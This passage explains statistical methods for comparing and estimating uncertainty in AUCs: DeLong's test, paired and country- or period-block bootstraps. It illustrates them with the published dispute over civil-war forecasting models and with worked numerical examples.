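### Comparing two models on the same cases

A difference between two AUCs has its own margin of error. Hanley and McNeil calculated how many cases a team needs to detect a difference between true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90. If the team tests the two models on separate cases, it needs 176 positives and 176 negatives for each model to have an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

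A difference between two models is much easier to detect when both are tested on the same cases, because a conflict that is hard to predict usually lowers both AUCs. Suppose the AUCs are 0.850 and 0.885, each with a standard error of 0.024. If the models are tested on separate cases, the standard error of the difference is 0.034, so a difference of 0.035 could easily be chance. If they are tested on the same cases and the chance errors in the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.015, and the difference is more than twice that. The two models' 95% intervals overlap in both situations, so overlapping intervals don't show that a difference is insignificant.

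DeLong's test estimates this standard error from the data. For each positive, let d be the share of negatives below it under the first model minus the same share under the second. For each negative, let e be the share of positives above it under the first model minus the share under the second. Ties count half. The difference between the AUCs, D, is the average of d, and:

SE(D)² = variance of d / m + variance of e / n

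If D is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

A paired bootstrap does the same by resampling. The analyst draws positives and negatives from the test set with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all, then calculates the difference between the two models' AUCs on that draw. After 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Both methods need a reasonable number of positives. With only 11, they have to use those 11 cases to estimate how much positives vary in general.

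### Eleven civil wars

In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) asked whether theory improves forecasts. They built a model from records of political events that theories of conflict escalation link to civil war, and reported that it outperformed models that used event data without such theories.

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their wider review of civil war prediction, examined how much the test could show. It had 15,744 rows but only 11 onsets. The reported AUC was 0.85, and when they resampled the test set, the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95. That is close to the exact interval calculated above for 11 positives. They also compared the escalation model with the article's four baselines:

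| Model, one-month forecasts | 95% interval for the AUC | One-sided p-value against the escalation model |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 0.66 to 0.95 | |
| Quad | 0.63 to 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Goldstein | 0.62 to 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Cameo | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.25 |

The p-value is the chance of an advantage at least this large if the two models were equally good. None of the p-values is near the usual 0.05 threshold, and those for the six-month forecasts were 0.24 to 0.47. A test with 11 onsets would detect only very large differences, so these results don't show that the models are equally good.

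It is unclear which forecast the 0.85 belongs to. *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict* (Beger, Morgan and Ward, 2021) quotes a passage from the original article that gives 0.82 for the one-month forecast and 0.85 for the six-month forecast. The escalation model's six-month interval, 0.64 to 0.93, is just as wide, so the conclusion is the same.

Beger and colleagues instead objected mainly to smoothing. An empirical ROC curve follows the ranking of the cases, so with 11 positives it climbs in 11 steps. Blair and Sambanis had replaced it with a smooth curve, which assumes that the scores could be rescaled to have a bell-shaped distribution among both the positives and the negatives. The area under such a curve need not equal the share of positive-negative pairs ranked in the right order. With empirical curves, several of the baselines did better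 than the escalation model. Beger and colleagues also found that two of the article's comparison models, based on countries' structural characteristics, were faulty, and that Blair and Sambanis had scored their forecasts for early 2016 against ongoing wars rather than new ones.

In *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, Blair and Sambanis (2021) say this is false. They call smoothing a "minor technical question" and argue that all of their critics' conclusions depend on a subjective preference for empirical curves. They also report further tests in which their model did as well as or better than the alternatives on a range of measures.

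Smoothing is a respectable method, though Hajian-Tilaki, Hanley and colleagues note in *A Comparison of Parametric and Nonparametric Approaches to ROC Analysis* that there is a lack of clear guidelines on when to prefer it. Hanley and McNeil recommend it for ratings with many ties, such as those of the CT scans described earlier, but they expected that scores from a statistical model would rarely need it and might not fit its assumption. A forecasting model produces scores of this kind, and 11 onsets are too few to check the assumption, so Beger and colleagues have the stronger technical argument.

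Their claim that other models are better has less support, because it depends on the same few onsets. If the models' ranking depends on how the curve is drawn, the test can't establish which model is best. Kapoor and Narayanan used the smoothed curves in their significance tests, as Blair and Sambanis prefer, and still found no significant advantage.

Nine of the 12 papers that Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed compared models without a significance test or margin of error. Colaresi and Mahmood, for example, compared two random forests whose AUCs differed by 0.02 on a test with 29 outbreaks. At their published AUC of 0.91, the formula gives each model a standard error of almost 0.04. A paired test would have been more precise, but the paper didn't include one.

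### Rows that move together

The formula, DeLong's test and the ordinary bootstrap all assume that rows are independent. Rows from the same country or month often aren't, and the confidence intervals are then usually too narrow.

The formula understates uncertainty most when forecast horizons overlap. With monthly rows and a 12-month horizon, a war that begins in mid-December makes all 12 of the country's rows for that year positive, so 11 wars can produce 132 positive rows. For an AUC of 0.85, the formula then gives a standard error of 0.021 and an interval of 0.81 to 0.89. But if the model gives the 12 rows before each war nearly the same score, they contain little more information than one row, and the standard error is still about 0.073, as it would be with 11 positive rows.

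Repeated events in the same country have a milder effect. Suppose the 100 onsets in the invented test occurred in 25 countries, four in each. If ρ is the correlation between the shares of negatives beaten by two onsets in the same country, and k is the number of onsets per country, the variance from the positives is larger by a factor of:

1 + (k − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 2.5 and the standard error rises from 0.024 to about 0.038. If the model gives each country a fixed score, ρ is 1 and the standard error is about 0.048, as if the test had only 25 positives.

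To estimate how uncertain an AUC is, the analyst resamples whole countries instead of rows. From a test on 200 countries, she draws 200 with replacement. If Mali comes up twice, all its rows go in twice. She calculates the AUC from the model's existing scores, repeats the draw 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results. To compare two models, she records the difference between their AUCs on each draw.

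Resampling by country doesn't always widen the interval. For the fixed list of 20 dangerous countries described earlier, the standard error is about 0.020 when resampling rows and 0.019 when resampling countries. Drawing a listed country twice adds well-ranked onsets, which raise the AUC, but it also adds peaceful months with the same high score, which lower it, so the two effects partly cancel.

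A regional crisis or a jump in food prices can start conflicts in several countries at once, so a model that misses one may miss them all. To account for such shared shocks, the analyst should resample whole months, or longer blocks if the effects last. With a 12-month horizon, the blocks should cover at least a year, though some wars will still have positive rows in two blocks.

When the blocks are long, there are few to draw from. A test on 2021–2024 has four yearly blocks, which can form only 35 different combinations, so the interval is very rough. A cautious team can resample once by country and once by period, then report the wider of the two intervals. Even that interval can be too narrow, because each method leaves out one kind of dependence.

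### Uncertainty about the next period

All these intervals apply only to the period the team tested, 2021–2024, because resampling its rows, countries or months reuses data from those years.

A very large test can therefore give a precise AUC that poorly predicts the AUC in the next test. In the advertising study, the logistic regression's AUC was about 0.014 higher in the Monday test than in the Sunday test. With about four million advertisements a day, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of roughly 0.0004, so the difference between the two days was more than 30 times the standard error.

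With several forecast origins, a team can check whether the AUC varies more between periods than sampling error would explain. Suppose it refits its model each January and gets AUCs of 0.88, 0.81, 0.86, 0.74 and 0.86 in five successive years, with 100 onsets a year. The average is 0.83, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.85 if sampling error is the only source of variation. But the yearly AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.057, more than twice the 0.025 expected from sampling error alone. A 95% prediction interval for the sixth year, based on only five values, runs from 0.66 to 1.00.

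With 20 onsets a year, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.057 in the yearly AUC. The same five AUCs would then not be evidence that the model's real performance had changed, and the 0.74 might be due to chance.

The prediction interval assumes that the sixth year is a random draw from the same distribution as the first five. The yearly results also aren't fully independent, because each January's model is trained on mostly the same rows as the one before.
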